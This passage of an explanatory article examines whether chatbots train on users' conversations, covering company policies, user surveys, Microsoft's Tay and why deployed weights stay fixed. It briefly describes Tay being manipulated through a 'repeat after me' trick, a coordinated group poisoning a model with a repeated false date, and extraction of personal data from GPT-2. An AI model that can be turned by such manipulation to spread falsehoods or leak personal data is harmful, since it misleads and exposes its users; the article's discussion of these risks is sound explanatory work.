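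Meta's position has also changed. Its *Privacy Matters* (2023) said that the company had not used its users' data to train Llama 2, its language model at the time. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that Meta said it could train on messages to its chatbots. Only people in Brazil and Europe could opt out then, though Meta promised not to use deleted content in future training.

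Business accounts usually have the opposite default. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' conversations unless the customer chooses to share them. Anthropic counts an employee's thumbs-up or thumbs-down as sharing, so the owner of a Team or Enterprise account can switch the buttons off. OpenAI lets organisations share feedback and other data, which it may use to evaluate and train models. Google has separate terms for work and school accounts.

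### From a stored chat to training data

A user's permission makes a conversation eligible for training, but the company may not use it. ChatGPT had about 700 million users in August 2025, so OpenAI has far more conversations to choose from than the 31,000 customer prompts it used for InstructGPT. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says the company separates chats from the user's ID and removes or obscures sensitive data. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes filtering for personal information and removing duplicates. Neither company says what share of eligible conversations it uses for training.

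If a company does select the exchange about MENACE, one way to use it is to turn it into text for the model to imitate. Google disconnects a subset of Gemini chats from users' accounts and has human reviewers check them for poor, inaccurate or harmful answers and suggest better ones. A reviewer might look up the date and write an answer that gives 1961, which a later model could learn from by supervised learning. The user's objection might help the reviewer find the mistake, but the reviewer would supply the right answer.

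The company could instead keep only the question and use it as a prompt in reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with its customers' prompts for InstructGPT. Training then uses part of the conversation but not the objection.

The user's own judgement affects the reward only if the company uses the objection or a thumbs-down as a rating. The company could train a reward model on the thumbs-down, as Meta did with hearts, or use the typed objection to work out which words were at fault, as Kleine Buening and colleagues did. The rules for ChatGPT and Claude don't specify which of these uses will apply to a given conversation.

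In each case, the effect appears in a later version of the model, for everyone who uses it. A user who asks the question again after an update can't tell whether their correction helped. The new model may give the right date because it trained on a web page about MENACE, or still give the wrong one because a single correction had too little influence.

If a user turns training off, Anthropic stops using their stored chats in future training runs. The data stays in models that have already been trained and in training that has already started, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*. A company can delete a chat from a database, but removing the chat's influence on the weights is harder because it is mixed with that of all the other training data.

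### What privacy policies leave out

Privacy policies are the main public record of these practices. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University examined 28 documents from six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They read the documents as they stood in May 2025 and later took account of Anthropic's change. They concluded that all six developers appeared to train on users' chats by default.

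The evidence was weaker for some companies than for others. Amazon's policies didn't mention training on chats, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot. Other companies wrote that they "may" use chats, and the researchers counted them as doing so unless they explicitly ruled it out. This is a sensible way to work out what users have agreed to, but it can't show how much chat data a company uses.

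The documents also omitted details that matter for the MENACE correction. Only Anthropic and Google stated in theirs that they trained on user feedback. OpenAI didn't specify this in its documents, though it does on its current help page. Only Microsoft described removing details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training. King and colleagues also ask whether companies keep the notes from memory features out of training.

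Policies on children differed. Microsoft said it would not train on chats from users it knew to be under 18, and Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 and did not say they treated minors' chats differently, so the researchers inferred that they probably trained on those chats too. OpenAI now lets a parent control the training setting on a linked teenager's account.

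Even the published information was hard to find. To cover ChatGPT, the researchers had to read six documents, including four pages of frequently asked questions. They didn't examine technical reports on particular models, which may contain more detail. Companies also change their policies often.

### What users believe

A chatbot accepts corrections immediately, which can lead users to think that their messages are training it. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people who used chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*. One believed that ChatGPT had a model personalised to her, because its answers had improved a lot within a conversation. She had mistaken an effect of the context for training. Another was reluctant to share an account because other people's messages might spoil the training of what she thought was her own model.

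Ten of the 19 interviewees, including these two, thought that their messages could serve as training data and influence ChatGPT's later answers. Eight thought that the system used their messages to judge whether an answer had satisfied them, and learned to produce more answers like the successful ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that this resembles the method behind InstructGPT. Many of the interviewees were therefore partly right, but 14 didn't know they could opt out of training. The interviews can show what kinds of belief exist, but 19 are too few to show how common each one is.

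A larger survey, *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025), asked 211 people in the United Kingdom who used chatbots at least monthly what they thought an opt-out does. About 76% had already considered that companies might train on their chats. Only 29% knew they could opt out, and 7% had done so.

The participants then chose the most likely effect of opting out:

| Expected effect of opting out | Share of participants |
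|---|---|
| No future training on my data, but the model keeps what it has learned | 54% |
| No future training on my data, and the model loses what it has learned | 36% |
| Training on my data continues | 10% |

The first answer is correct. Participants were similarly confused about deleting chats, and about 43% expected deletion to remove, within days, what the model had learned. The participants came from a paid survey site and over 70% had a degree, so they may have known more than the average user.

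*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) asked 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support to rate imaginary chatbots with different privacy controls. Of the nine controls, the option to opt out of training made people feel least protected. Its odds of getting a higher protection rating were about a quarter of those for a button that deletes conversations. Some people hadn't thought about training until they saw the option, and others didn't understand it. One didn't know whether their information "trains only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot". The study doesn't report how many people shared that uncertainty, and people may react differently to a chatbot they actually use than to an imaginary one.

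These studies show that people are often confused about whom training affects and whether they can undo it. None of the studies included a direct question about whether a chatbot's weights change while people talk to it, so they don't show what share of people believe that it learns from everyone immediately.

Willison gives the example of a company that bans chatbots because it mistakenly thinks a model instantly memorises everything employees type and might repeat it to anyone. The company still has some reason for caution, because the provider stores the messages and a security breach could expose them. But a ban based on that mistake may also cover business accounts whose terms rule out training.

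### Tay

The famous failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay may have made the belief more convincing. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, where it wrote like an American teenager. The company advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. Within a day, Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

Two days after the release, Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft, blamed a coordinated attack in which some users exploited a vulnerability in Tay, but he didn't explain what the vulnerability was. Some of the abuse occurred because Tay would repeat a message if a user told it to "repeat after me". A program can copy text this way without learning anything.

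Other offensive posts weren't direct copies. Tay might have stored users' phrases and reused them with other people, or Microsoft might have been updating Tay's weights. Some posts might have been poor replies to provocative questions, with no learning involved. Microsoft didn't publish enough detail to show which of these happened. Tay shows that strangers can quickly make a public chatbot behave badly, but it's weak evidence that a chatbot learned by changing its weights, and even weaker evidence that it learned from rewards.

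### Why companies keep the weights fixed

If every message changed the weights that all users share, a group could do lasting damage by repeating a lie. If a thousand people told the chatbot that Michie described MENACE in 1971, other users would get the wrong date. With fixed weights, each person's false claim can affect only the answers in their own conversation. The delay before training also gives the company time to remove such messages.

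Immediate updates would be bad for privacy too. OpenAI explains that a model's weights don't contain copies of its training data, but training can make a particular sequence of words so probable that the model reproduces it exactly. Malki and colleagues cite work in which researchers extracted people's names and addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. If someone's address got into the weights, the only sure way to remove it would be to retrain the model from scratch, which is too expensive for every request. Methods for removing selected information from a trained model don't yet work reliably on large language models.

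Companies also need a stable version to test. If the weights changed with every conversation, the version being tested would be out of date before the tests finished. Undoing a bad update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would also be harder, because the company would have to work out which of many versions was the last good one.

Giving each user a separate set of weights would limit some of this damage, since one person's lies and secrets would only enter that person's copy of the model. But the company would have to store, run and test hundreds of millions of variants.

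Even true and harmless corrections can damage a model, because the same weights affect many different answers. For example, a toy model might have three weights, a, b and c. Its answer to an old question is a + b, which should equal 1, and its answer to a new question is b + c, which should equal 0. Earlier training has left a and b at 0.5 and c at 0, so the model gets the old question right but answers 0.5 to the new one.

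Training on the new question alone lowers b and c equally until they add up to 0, with b at 0.25 and c at −0.25. The answer to the old question is now 0.75, which is wrong, even though no training example involved that question.

In a large model, this can seriously weaken existing abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The toy model could have got both answers right if a and b had stayed at 0.5 and c had dropped to −0.5. Training on both questions together leads to a solution that does this, though not necessarily with those exact numbers. OpenAI reduced forgetting in InstructGPT this way. Mixing old and new examples is easier in a planned training run than after every message.

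### A sleep phase for language models

Research on continual learning aims to let a model keep learning without losing what it has already learned. Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni propose a regular sleep phase for language models in Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published on 27 October 2026. The underlying paper, *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), argues that models should alternate between waking and sleeping throughout their lives instead of having separate periods for training and use.

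While awake, the model takes in text and holds new information in short-term memory. During sleep, it stops accepting input and processes what it has collected. IT之家's *告别知识截止日* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, describes two stages. The first, consolidation, moves information from short-term memory into the long-term weights. It adds new weights, including specialised memory blocks, and uses distillation, which trains one network to reproduce another's outputs.

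Adding weights can reduce forgetting because new information doesn't have to overwrite old information. If the toy model had a fourth weight, d, that affected only the new question, training could make both answers right by setting d to −0.5 and leaving a, b and c unchanged.

The second stage is called dreaming. Unlike Anthropic's process of the same name, it trains the model. The model writes practice examples, filters them and uses reinforcement learning to improve on them. In this account, users' messages supply information to store, but users' approval isn't the reward.

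*Language Models Need Sleep* contrasts its approach with earlier work by Lin and colleagues, in which a model used idle time to summarise past conversations for the next session. Like a memory feature, that method changes the model's context but leaves its weights unchanged.

According to IT之家, the sleep framework outperformed several other methods at translation, absorbing facts, mathematics and understanding long texts. The model's performance hardly declined when it learned unfamiliar languages in stages, and it could handle contexts of up to about ten million tokens. These tests address forgetting, but they don't show that the method would be safe with millions of users, some of whom lie or reveal secrets. A model that retains new information well could also retain a user's false claim, such as a wrong date.

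As of early December 2026, no large general chatbot appears to update its weights during conversations. Google Research describes today's deployed models as largely static. *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch the Index, and Nobody Will Announce It* (Forrester, 2026), a commentary from mid-November, still discusses what would happen if Google released the sleep method in a product. Cursor's Composer comes closer to updating during use, but its weights also stay fixed between releases.
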